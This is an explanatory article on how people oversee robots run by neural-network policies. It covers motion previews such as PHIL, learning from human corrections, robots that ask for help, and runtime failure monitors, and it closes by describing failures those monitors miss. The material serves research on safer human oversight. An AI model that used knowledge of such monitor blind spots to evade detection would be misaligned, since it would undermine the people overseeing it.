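# Human control of robots run by neural networks, and why oversight after the fact falls short

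## How a neural network moves a robot, and when a person can step in

Robots have traditionally followed programs that engineers wrote line by line. Many newer ones are controlled by a neural network, which uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A computer sets the weights during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score. Human control of such a robot means everything people do to keep its movements within bounds: setting limits before it starts, approving or correcting its motions, taking over the controls, and examining afterwards what happened. What each of these can achieve depends largely on timing, which in turn depends on how the network produces a movement.

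### From camera image to motor command

Any autonomous robot repeats a cycle in which sensors take in information, software processes it, and the machine acts without further human intervention, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). In newer robots, a trained neural network called the policy does the processing, turning sensor readings and instructions into motor commands.

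Zhang and Deng (2026) report in their survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that nearly all current policies output a target position rather than a force, 5 to 50 times a second. The target is either a set of joint angles or a location for the gripper. A conventional servo controller, running at up to 1,000 cycles a second, compares the actual position with the target and computes the torque needed to close the gap. The servo cannot distinguish a contact that the task requires from an obstacle. If the arm presses against something, the torque rises until the object gives way or a limit trips.

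Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having a vision-language model that encodes the camera images and a written instruction, and an attached "action expert" that converts the result into movements. The language part lets an operator state the task in ordinary words. One example is Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which has about 5 billion weights, 860 million of them in the action expert. Its inputs are up to four camera views, the robot's joint positions and a text such as "peel vegetables".

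Most of the training data for such models are demonstrations. A person steers a robot through the task while a computer records what the sensors registered and which commands followed. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\,C_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *a* the next stretch of commands, *o* the recent observations and *C* the instruction. The formula rewards resemblance to the data and has no term for danger or success. Ai and colleagues also train on failed and clumsy attempts, which people have labelled with a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mark for mistakes. While the robot is operating, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

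The other method is trial and error, or reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training strengthens those that score well. The robot maker Figure trained its humanoid's balance network this way, entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. On physical robots, developers often combine the two methods. *ALOE* (2026) describes starting from a few demonstrations and then letting the policy practise while a person supervises. In a task with a phone, the person takes over by remote control when the robot is about to drop or damage it, and the corrections are added to the training data. The person intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves.

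### Action chunks

One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng, but joint controllers need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. Engineers close this gap by having the policy predict an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands, in each pass.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a headset display of predicted motion in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, using a robot arm that ran at 20 commands per second. Each prediction contained 30 commands, or 1.5 seconds of motion. After the arm had run 10 commands, which took half a second, a new prediction replaced the remaining 20. The robot therefore always had between 1 and 1.5 seconds of motion planned, but it was due to carry out only the first half second of each prediction.

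During that half second, all the commands come from one old image. Wen and colleagues give the average age of the image behind a command as (*n* − 1)/2 + *L* control steps, where *n* is the number of commands the robot executes per chunk and *L* is the network's computing time in steps. With 10 commands of 50 milliseconds each, the average age is 225 milliseconds even if computing takes no time, and 325 milliseconds if it takes a tenth of a second. If someone nudges the object in the meantime, only the servo responds, and it holds to the commanded position even if that no longer makes sense.

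Such delays matter even when no person is involved. Wen and colleagues simulated tasks with targets moving at 0.1 metres per second, so a target travels one centimetre during a computing time of 100 milliseconds. That delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Old images did the most harm in tasks that needed precision, and pauses for computing did the most harm in tasks that needed continuous motion.

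Other robots receive commands at different rates. π0.7 predicts a chunk of 50 commands and executes 15 or 25 of them before the next chunk replaces it. Most of its robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second and is replaced after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The heavier UR5e arms take 20 commands a second, so the same chunk covers 2.5 seconds. Helix 02, Figure's humanoid system from January 2026, has three layers: a slow one for language and goals, a faster one that sends joint targets 200 times a second, and the balance network, which commands the actuators 1,000 times a second.

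Nobody can approve individual commands at 20 a second, let alone 1,000, so human control has to apply to something larger, such as a chunk of commands, a step of the task, the range of permitted commands, or the policy as a whole.

### Why nobody can read the faults off the weights

Figure's balance network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. If the old program made the robot stumble, an engineer could, with patience, find the responsible lines and change them. The new network's 10 million weights contain no such lines. Aviation has encountered the same problem because its software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace requirements to code and back. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), this tracing fails for a trained network because the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and the requirements document specifies neither.

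Watching the network's internal activity is of limited help. At each step, a layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, and no single number has a meaning a person could name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation. The network represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the gripper's next action, is spread over several numbers. When the gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell from these numbers whether the network represented the bowl in the wrong place or triggered the grip too early.

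A fault can also stay hidden through any number of successful runs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a policy that reliably put a can of soup into a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the arm put the soup on the floor. They then recorded the network's internal activity during one task and injected it while the cameras showed a different scene. The arm repeated the first task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The policy had apparently stored a good deal of fixed movement instead of a way to find the basket, a fault that would not show in runs with the basket in its usual place.

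An alternative is to prove mathematically that a network is safe, which mathematicians have done for a small one that steers aircraft away from collisions. But exact proof is an NP-complete problem, so the effort required by every known method grows explosively as networks get larger, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that only a limited range of properties can be expressed for such a proof. The rule "turn away if the other aircraft is this close" is an inequality over a handful of inputs, but "do not pinch anyone's hand" is much harder to write as a condition on camera pixels.

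The opacity is partial, and it is shrinking. Ahmed and colleagues trained a second network to re-express a policy's activity as a larger set of features, few of them active at once, and kept a feature's name only if it still fitted on new runs. For twelve of fourteen kinds of motion, forcing a single named feature to stay on in a VLA called OpenVLA raised the share of steps in which the arm moved the named way from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. On another model, alarms based on the named features separated failing runs from successful ones with a score of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This makes the method a good runtime monitor, a program that watches a running policy and raises an alarm when it predicts failure. It does not let an engineer find and remove the network's faults before delivery, and it includes no way to rescue the task once the alarm sounds.

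Even a machine whose workings people fully understood would need some outside control. The ICRC gives the example of a landmine, which has a simple and reliable mechanism, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it. A trained policy's mechanism is also hard to understand, which led the philosopher Andreas Matthias to argue in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does.

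### One motion, and the points where a person can act

Take an arm that lowers a bowl onto a plate, with the 20-per-second setting from above, and leave the network's computing time aside.

| When | What the robot does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to months before | Stands idle | Set limits on speed, force or working area |
| Just before the motion | Waits, if its software has stopped to request help | Answer the question or suggest a path |
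| 0 s | Turns one camera image into 30 predicted commands | Preview the path, if a display shows it |
| 0 to 0.5 s | Executes the first 10 commands | Take over |
| 0.5 s | Replaces the other 20 with a new prediction | Preview the new path, or take over |
| After the motion | Has placed the bowl or broken it | Review the recording, then correct, retrain, recall or penalise |

Limits, answers and corrections based on a preview are all control before action, because they take effect before the robot makes the motion. In a takeover, a person takes control from the policy while the robot is running, either before or after damage occurs. Review is retrospective oversight. The preview covers 1.5 seconds but gives less warning than that, because the first command in a chunk starts at once and the later ones may change. A person can also steer some robots with words. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7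 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer by giving it one spoken-style instruction per step. This kind of coaching directs the steps of a task, not the individual chunks.

People usually describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used the phrases for weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command, while one with a human on the loop operates under the oversight of an operator who can override it. Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) sharpens the distinction by considering what happens if the person does nothing. If the person is in the loop, the process yields no result; if the person is on the loop, it runs by itself, though the person could stop or change it.

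By this test, answering a robot's request puts a person in the loop only if the robot waits for the answer. Takeover is on the loop, and so is the preview in the headset experiment, because the arm keeps moving while the person looks. If the arm paused for confirmation, the person would be in the loop. Baum and Laux also count limits set beforehand ("anticipatory") and periodic review ("asynchronous") as on the loop. One machine can combine several arrangements. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. Its emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to correct, though a person may have adjusted its sensitivity in advance.

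The difference decides what a slow or absent person costs. Behind a gate the robot stands still and the work waits. With a switch the robot carries on. (Standing still is not always harmless either: the ICRC mentions a self-driving car that stops at speed on a busy highway.)

Unless a robot waits for approval before it moves, a person reviewing its output can only improve the next motion, because the output takes effect as the arm moves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates real-time oversight, which halts or changes a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system to prevent future harm. The two can blur for software that produces documents. A radiologist, for example, can correct a machine-written report hours later if nobody has acted on it.

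### The claim that human control is failing

Some people conclude from these facts that human control of robots is becoming inadequate. Baum and Laux argue more cautiously that the speed, opacity and scale of autonomous systems may make oversight that reacts to events ineffective, while limits set in advance remain workable. The ICRC had earlier said that a supervisor on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working means of intervening, and warned that even these do not guarantee effective control.

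The full claim is that people are too slow, too inattentive, too few or too inaccurate. They react after the bowl has fallen. They stop watching a machine that nearly always succeeds, or they accept its output without an adequate check, which psychologists call automation bias. One person may have to supervise dozens of robots. Someone who responds in time may still choose worse than a simple automatic stop would have. Each of these problems needs to be tested with evidence, and each affects different rows of the timeline. Slow reactions are a serious problem for takeover but hardly matter for a speed limit that someone set last month, which fails only if the limit was wrong or the software did not enforce it.

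## Previewing and correcting a motion before the robot makes it

The simplest way to control a motion in advance is to have the machine propose it and wait for a person to approve it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did this with its Perseverance rover in December 2025. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover live. Human planners normally lay out a trail of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, for the rover to follow. For two drives, the AI model Claude planned the trail from orbital images instead. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the rover drivers split the route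 more precisely at a narrow corridor, because photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples beside it more clearly. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

Approval was easy here because the rover could stand still while people checked the plan, and each approval covered a long drive (the second took two and a half hours). The engineers also had pictures that the planner lacked, so they could find problems it couldn't. A robot arm at a kitchen table has few of these advantages. Whether approval is practical there depends mostly on how much motion each approval covers.

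### Approving a plan, a path or a chunk

A task plan in words covers more of the robot's behavior than other kinds of preview. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface in which a language model turns a typed request into a list of steps such as "pick" and "pour". The user can reorder the steps, change a position or rephrase the request, and can watch the result in a simulation before starting the two physical arms. Because the simulation includes physics, it shows whether a bowl released at the edge of a bin lands inside or falls off the side. In a trial with 35 people, users felt more in control and found the robot more transparent than with a version that hid the plan.

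Feeling in control does not guarantee a good plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with software assistants on everyday tasks such as booking flights. Their edits to the assistants' plans fixed some flawed ones but made others worse, and plausible-looking plans led them to trust the assistant when it was wrong. Corrections can also take several attempts. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people corrected a robot's plan in ordinary language, and everyone eventually got a working plan, after an average of 2.4 rounds.

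In *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to draw the gripper's intended path on the camera image, as a line through at most five points, before it predicts any motor commands. A user can draw a different line, and the model then predicts commands from the image with that line on it. Lee and colleagues consider this more reliable than words, which are vague about distances and end points. But the line is two-dimensional, while the arm moves in three dimensions, and it is only one of the model's inputs, so the arm is not guaranteed to follow it.

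In a stricter design, described in *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), software plans the whole trajectory, shows it to an AI model for review, and replays exactly that trajectory if the model accepts it. The robot is simulated, and the simulation pauses during the review, so the robot is still where it was when the software planned the motion. A policy that makes a new prediction every half second cannot guarantee that the motion will match the preview, because it would have to stop responding to new camera images.

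People are also worse at judging a previewed path than one might expect. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 novices whether an arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions in three ways:

- With a headset that drew the arm's future poses over the real table, they were right 76% of the time.
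- With a 3D view on a monitor, they were right 66% of the time.
- With no preview, watching the arm move with a stop button in hand, they were right 60% of the time.

The difference between the monitor and no preview could be chance. Everyone also did the condition without a preview first, so practice may explain part of the headset's lead over it. The blocks partly hid one another, which made the task hard. Still, people with the headset misjudged about one motion in four, although the arm stood still and they looked for 12 seconds on average. (With the monitor they took 19 seconds.)

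Approving each chunk separately is impractical. A policy that starts a new chunk every half second would need 60 approvals for a 30-second task. If each approval took 12 seconds, the task would take more than twelve minutes. In PHIL ("Proactive Human-in-the-Loop"), a headset system by Jiang and colleagues, the arm therefore carries on unless the person objects.

### How PHIL works

The operator wears a headset that draws over the real workspace. For each new chunk, it draws a blue line and a red line to show where the gripper's two fingertips will go over the next 1.5 seconds, with darker colours for later moments. The gap between the lines shows whether the gripper will be open or closed.

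If the lines lead somewhere wrong, the operator holds down a trigger on a hand controller, and the gripper follows the operator's hand. In one task, the arm had to put a carrot into a pot. The operator took over when the lines missed the carrot, or when they led towards the pot before the gripper had picked up the carrot.

During the takeover, the policy still predicts a new chunk every half second, which the headset draws but the arm does not execute. The operator can see what the policy would do next and releases the trigger once that looks right. The policy then resumes control immediately.

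PHIL stores these unexecuted predictions for training. It counts each one as rejected except the last, which the operator accepted by letting go. It pairs each rejected prediction with the 30 commands that the robot executed starting at the same moment. Both sequences in a pair start from the same physical situation and last 1.5 seconds. A three-second takeover produces about six predictions and so about five pairs.

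The operator never marks a prediction as bad, so the software has to infer this from the trigger. If the predictions became acceptable a second or two before the operator released it, PHIL would label good chunks as rejected.

Holding the trigger replaces the policy completely. Chan and Kao (2026) offer a milder correction in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*. A simple input from the user shifts the commands that a VLA is about to predict, while the VLA still handles the movement's fine details. The method needs no retraining.

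### Learning from rejected and corrected pairs

Training then has to make the policy favour the person's motion over its own. Let ℓ(*A*, *c*) be the ordinary imitation loss for a chunk *A* in a situation *c*, meaning the policy's inputs at that moment. This loss is small if the network would readily produce the chunk and large if it would not. With *A*⁺ for the executed chunk and *A*⁻ for the rejected one, PHIL computes the difference

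$$\Delta_{\theta}=\ell_{\theta}(A^{-},c)-\ell_{\theta}(A^{+},c)$$

and minimises the preference loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_{\theta})\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss changes with Δ. If the policy still favours its own chunk, Δ is negative. The loss is about 3.05 at βΔ = −3, 0.69 at 0, and 0.05 at +3. Training therefore changes the weights strongly while the policy favours the rejected motion, and very little once it clearly favours the correction.

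The preference loss only compares two chunks. The network could reduce it by making the rejected motion less likely without learning the correction properly. PHIL therefore adds the imitation loss on the original demonstrations, which also keeps the policy from forgetting them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

The weight λ sets how much the comparisons count.

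### What the tests found

Jiang and colleagues gave a physical arm four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot (pot on the stove, carrot in the pot, lid on), and putting a lemon in a drawer, which it had to open first and close afterwards. They tested two types of policy. One was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a chunk of actions. The other was X-VLA, a pretrained VLA, which did every task except picking up the banana.

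The policies first learned from 3 to 30 demonstrations. For each combination of policy, task and number of demonstrations, an operator then supervised five episodes with the preview and five without it. After retraining, each policy made 25 attempts on its own.

PHIL was compared mainly with HG-DAgger, an established method that trains a policy to imitate people's corrections, which in this case were made without a preview. The diffusion policy's mean success rate was 44.0% with HG-DAgger and 70.3% with PHIL. For X-VLA, the rates were 57.8% with HG-DAgger and 76.9% with PHIL. The largest gain over an uncorrected policy was in the lemon task, where X-VLA never succeeded after ten demonstrations alone but succeeded in 92% of attempts after five episodes of PHIL corrections.

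These figures do not show that the preview made the difference, because PHIL also uses a different training method. Jiang and colleagues separated the two effects in a further test of the diffusion policy with the fewest demonstrations. They also tried a mixture of two episodes with preview and three without. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training method | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
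|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Imitation | Without preview | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| Imitation | With preview | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Imitation | Mixed | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
| Preference | Without preview | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Preference | With preview | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
| Preference | Mixed | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With 25 attempts per cell, each attempt changes the success rate by four percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about ten points. The preview's three-point gain under plain imitation could therefore easily be due to chance. The preview clearly helped only when combined with the preference loss, where mean success rose from 31% to 54%.

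Plain imitation of a mixture of previewed and late corrections did about as well as PHIL, at 52%, but training on the same mixture with the preference loss left the policy slightly worse than no correction at all. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the poor result. It matters in practice because an operator who uses a preview will sometimes still react late, which produces mixed data.

The preview had a clearer effect on how the robots moved. Someone who steps in after an error has to back the arm out first, and a policy that imitates the correction learns to back out even when nothing is wrong. Jiang and colleagues trained policies on each kind of correction by plain imitation, then counted these unnecessary recovery motions in 120 successful episodes for each kind. Policies trained on corrections without a preview made 214, and those trained on previewed corrections made 21.

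All of these tests measured how well a policy worked afterwards, without supervision. Jiang and colleagues did not report how many errors the operator prevented during the supervised episodes, how many got past the preview, or how often the operator took over unnecessarily. They expect the preview to reduce mental effort but did not measure that either. The tests therefore support PHIL as a way to teach a robot, but provide little evidence about how well it prevents errors while an operator is supervising.

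### The forerunner in simulation

PHIL builds on a method that Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tested in simulated driving. Their policy predicts one action at a time instead of a chunk, so the software forecasts the next second by assuming the car repeats its current action. The screen shows the predicted path as a row of dots, which turn red if the path leads to a collision. The person can then take over with a gamepad.

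The two methods construct their pairs differently. PHIL compares two motions from a situation that the robot was really in. Cai and colleagues apply one correction to several situations that the car would have reached if nobody had stepped in. If a driver steers left now, the software assumes that steering left would also have been right 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds later. This produces training examples for dangerous places that the car never visited, but the assumption gets less accurate the further ahead it reaches. Cai and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how far the trained policy π_n falls short of the human's policy π_h:

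$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\!\left(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

*J* is the expected total reward, and ε is the error left over from training. The term δ_pref measures how often the copied correction is wrong, and δ_dist measures how poorly the training examples match the situations the policy meets. As the software looks further ahead, δ_pref grows and δ_dist shrinks. In the driving task, the best compromise was looking four steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead.

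Five students trained the driving policy. After 10,000 steps it completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the next best method, and the students had driven for 29% of the steps instead of 49%. In two simulated arm tasks, trained networks replaced the human trainers. Success rates reached 80% for wiping a table and 51% for fitting a ring over a peg, compared with 58% and 35% for the best alternatives.

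These results also come more from the training method than from the preview. In the tests with stand-ins, every method's stand-in used the same kind of forecast to decide when to take over, so the forecast cannot explain the differences between methods in the driving and tabletop tests. When Cai and colleagues removed the preference loss and kept plain imitation, the success rate in driving fell from 81% to 42%. They acknowledge that their method assumes the person always knows the right correction and carries it out accurately.

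A robot can learn from rejected actions without a preview. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot while a person watched and took over when necessary. A second network learned to score the person's actions +1 and the overridden actions −1, and the policy learned to choose high-scoring actions. Within 15 minutes, the robots learned to follow a person or to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front of them.

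### What a preview cannot show

A preview like PHIL's gives the operator little time to stop a mistake, because the arm does not wait for the operator. Novices in the test by Rosen and colleagues needed 12 seconds to judge each motion. Those were entire motions around an awkward pile of blocks, and a trained operator following a continuous display should need less time, but probably still too much to check every chunk for a narrow miss. The operator can realistically notice only a gross error, such as the arm setting off towards the wrong object. Errors with later consequences may not show at all, since a 1.5-second path does not reveal that the pot will end up where the lid no longer fits.

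PHIL also draws the future path of the fingertips but not of the elbow, which can knock over a glass while the gripper stays clear of it. In a pilot study with six people, *ReachVox* (2025) tested a display of the whole arm as a series of semi-transparent poses along a path. The poses helped people judge how much space the robot would need but cluttered the view and hid important parts of the workspace, so the main study left this display out. Simplifying the path can also mislead users. Three participants in the design study for *EVE* (2024) reported that a straight line did not convey how the arm would really move, and the developers replaced it with the exact curve.

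Even an exact path shows only positions, not force. Most policies output target positions and leave the force to the servo, so the path for placing a bowl gently on a plate can look the same as the path for pressing down until the bowl cracks. The difference may come from a few millimetres in height or a slightly thicker plate than usual. A physics simulation like the one Schroder and colleagues use can show contact, but only as accurately as it reproduces the objects on the table.

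A system can also predict what the camera will see. The system in *TrAct* (2026) generates several possible chunks, produces a short video of the predicted result of each, and has another model score the videos. A person could watch them instead, but a video of a 1.5-second chunk takes 1.5 seconds to play at normal speed, and a policy running at PHIL's pace would have replaced the chunk long before the video ended.

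## Robots that ask a person for help

A preview is useful only while someone is looking at it. Alternatively, the person can do other things until the robot asks for help. This requires a trigger, a rule that software uses to determine, from some measure of uncertainty, when the robot should stop and ask. The person is then involved only when the trigger is met. If it is too sensitive, the robot interrupts so often that the person gains little over watching it all day, and if it is too lax, the robot carries on with its mistakes.

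### A calibrated set of options

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a trigger called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. In the paper's example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers this multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability the model gives each letter.

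These probabilities are unreliable on their own, because language models often give a high probability to a wrong answer. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases with known answers:

1. People collect *N* example situations and mark the right option in each.
2. For each example, the software computes a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
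3. The user chooses a tolerable failure rate ε. The software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, rounding up. Call this score *q*.
4. In a new situation, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

Suppose nine examples have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, and the user tolerates a 20% failure rate. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is the eighth score, 0.70, and the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives them 0.80 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl stays in the set, and the robot takes it without asking.

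The method works because the score of a new situation from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the ten places among the nine old scores. In at least eight cases out of ten, it is no higher than the eighth score, so the right option is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a worse model produces larger sets and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E regardless of content, the robot's plans were still right 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

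A mobile robot in an office kitchen, given 400 labelled examples and a target of 85%, chose the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed only 76% of the tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of a step, not whether the arm carries it out successfully. In another test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. It completed 74% of trials, against a target of 75% and 38% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot should ask fewer questions in ordinary use.

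The guarantee also holds only if the person answers correctly, and a remote worker has already given a robotaxi a wrong answer. Asking a person about the options is pointless if none of them is good. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses this case for policies that output motions. The policy proposes several motions, and a calibrated vision-language model picks one or none. Depending on the kind of uncertainty, the system then acts, asks the user a question, or requests retraining.

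### A threshold on novelty and risk

KnowNo fixes the success rate and lets the number of questions vary. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does the reverse. A human supervisor chooses a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets its thresholds to match.

It measures novelty and risk. To measure novelty, several copies of the policy are trained on different random samples of the demonstrations. Their commands differ more when a situation is unfamiliar, so the variance of the commands shows how new the situation is. To measure risk, another network estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal from the current state, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. The risk measure is necessary because some familiar moments are still difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

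With a budget of 1%, the software sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the states the robot has visited so far score above each one. After 10,000 steps, each threshold is roughly the hundredth-highest score. The robot calls the person when either score exceeds its threshold. It gets control back only when the person's commands are close to what the policy would have done and the risk is below its median. This stricter condition keeps the robot from calling again a moment later. In the ring task, novelty triggered a call in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the stated budget.

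After training with these calls, the simulated arm succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts on its own. It succeeded in 57 when trained with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and decides when to step in. When the robot could also call for help during the test, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 without the risk measure and 12 without the novelty measure.

Hoque and colleagues then had ten people look after three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, the participants played a memory card game until a robot called for help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. When the same people watched all three robots continuously, with no game to play, the robots completed 5.1. A good trigger can therefore work better than constant watching, at least with several robots and a small group of novices. With an older trigger called SafeDAgger, the robots called 22 times, compared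 with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and completed 3.0 tasks, fewer than under constant watching.

Frequent calls are expensive because the person has to work out each time what is going on. Hoque and colleagues express the burden as

$$B = C\,(L+I)$$

where *C* is the number of calls, *L* the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and *I* the length of the intervention. A budget limits *C* only while new situations resemble the old ones. A single unusual event can make many robots call together, as when a power cut in San Francisco set off a burst of confirmation requests from the robotaxis of the company Waymo.

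### How current monitors raise an alarm

Running several copies of a policy is impractical when each has billions of weights, so runtime monitors for VLAs need a signal that takes less computation. The probability that the VLA assigns to its own commands is one such signal, but it is nearly useless in raw form. *SAFE* (2025) tested four versions of it on simulated tasks, and their average scores at telling failed runs from successful ones were between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. *INSIGHT* (2025) had more success with a second network that tracks how these probabilities change over time. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise found that a trained predictor of uncertainty outperformed the raw spread of the probabilities. Its robot adds an expert's corrections to a memory that the policy consults, with the aim of asking for help less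 often later.

The monitor in *SAFE* reads the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before they become commands. A small network turns them into a value between 0 and 1 at each step, and one version of the monitor adds these values up over the run. The monitor learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. Conformal prediction again sets the alarm threshold, which varies over time. This time it uses successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of successes will trigger a false alarm. The method does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. In simulation, the version that adds up the values scored 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones, and it added less than a millisecond of computing time.

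Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for recorded failures. One of their two signals measures how far the internal features are from those in the policy's training data. The other compares overlapping action chunks. In the PHIL experiments, for example, the 20 commands that the arm left unexecuted cover the same period as the first 20 of the next chunk. If the policy has a steady plan, the two should agree. With *H* commands per chunk and *R* of them executed, the disagreement is

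$$\hat{s}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{v_d}\cdot\frac{1}{H-R}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\left|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,d}-a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\right|$$

Here *a* is a target position of the gripper, *d* runs over the three directions in space, and *v* is the distance the new chunk covers in that direction. Dividing by *v* makes a two-centimetre disagreement count for more in a small, precise motion than in a wide sweep.

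A single change of plan may be justified, so the monitor smooths the disagreement score, giving each new disagreement a weight of one tenth and the previous score a weight of nine tenths. This smoothing causes a delay. If a policy's predictions suddenly began to disagree by a constant amount, the smoothed score would take seven predictions to reach half that amount, or 3.5 seconds at PHIL's pace. The feature signal does not have this delay, and an alarm goes off when either signal crosses its threshold.

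Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six physical tasks with two VLAs. The monitor scored between 0.63 and 1.00, where 1 is the maximum, on a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. At a fixed threshold in a task with blocks, it caught 52% of one policy's failures with no false alarms, and 82% of the other's.

A third kind of monitor estimates how much of the task is left. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a weighted sum of a VLA's internal features, fitted to the share of time remaining in successful demonstrations. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, the share remaining after 10 seconds should be 0.5. If the estimate is still 0.8, the robot is 0.3 behind, and the alarm goes off if that gap exceeds the threshold.

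In simulation, this method scored 0.909 at separating whole failed runs from successful ones and 0.788 at telling whether the robot had already failed at a given moment. With false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it caught 64% of failures, on average 60% of the way through the run. It caught none in the first quarter of the run and 19% by the halfway point. On a physical arm, it scored 0.78 on individual moments.

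### Failures that the alarms miss

All these signals depend on something unusual happening inside the policy or in its motion. Seligmann and colleagues say their monitor can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features look normal and its successive chunks agree. A failure like the one Grant and colleagues described, in which an arm smoothly puts the soup where the basket used to be, could be hard to detect for the same reason. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is doing the right task, and warn against relying on the monitor alone for safety around people.

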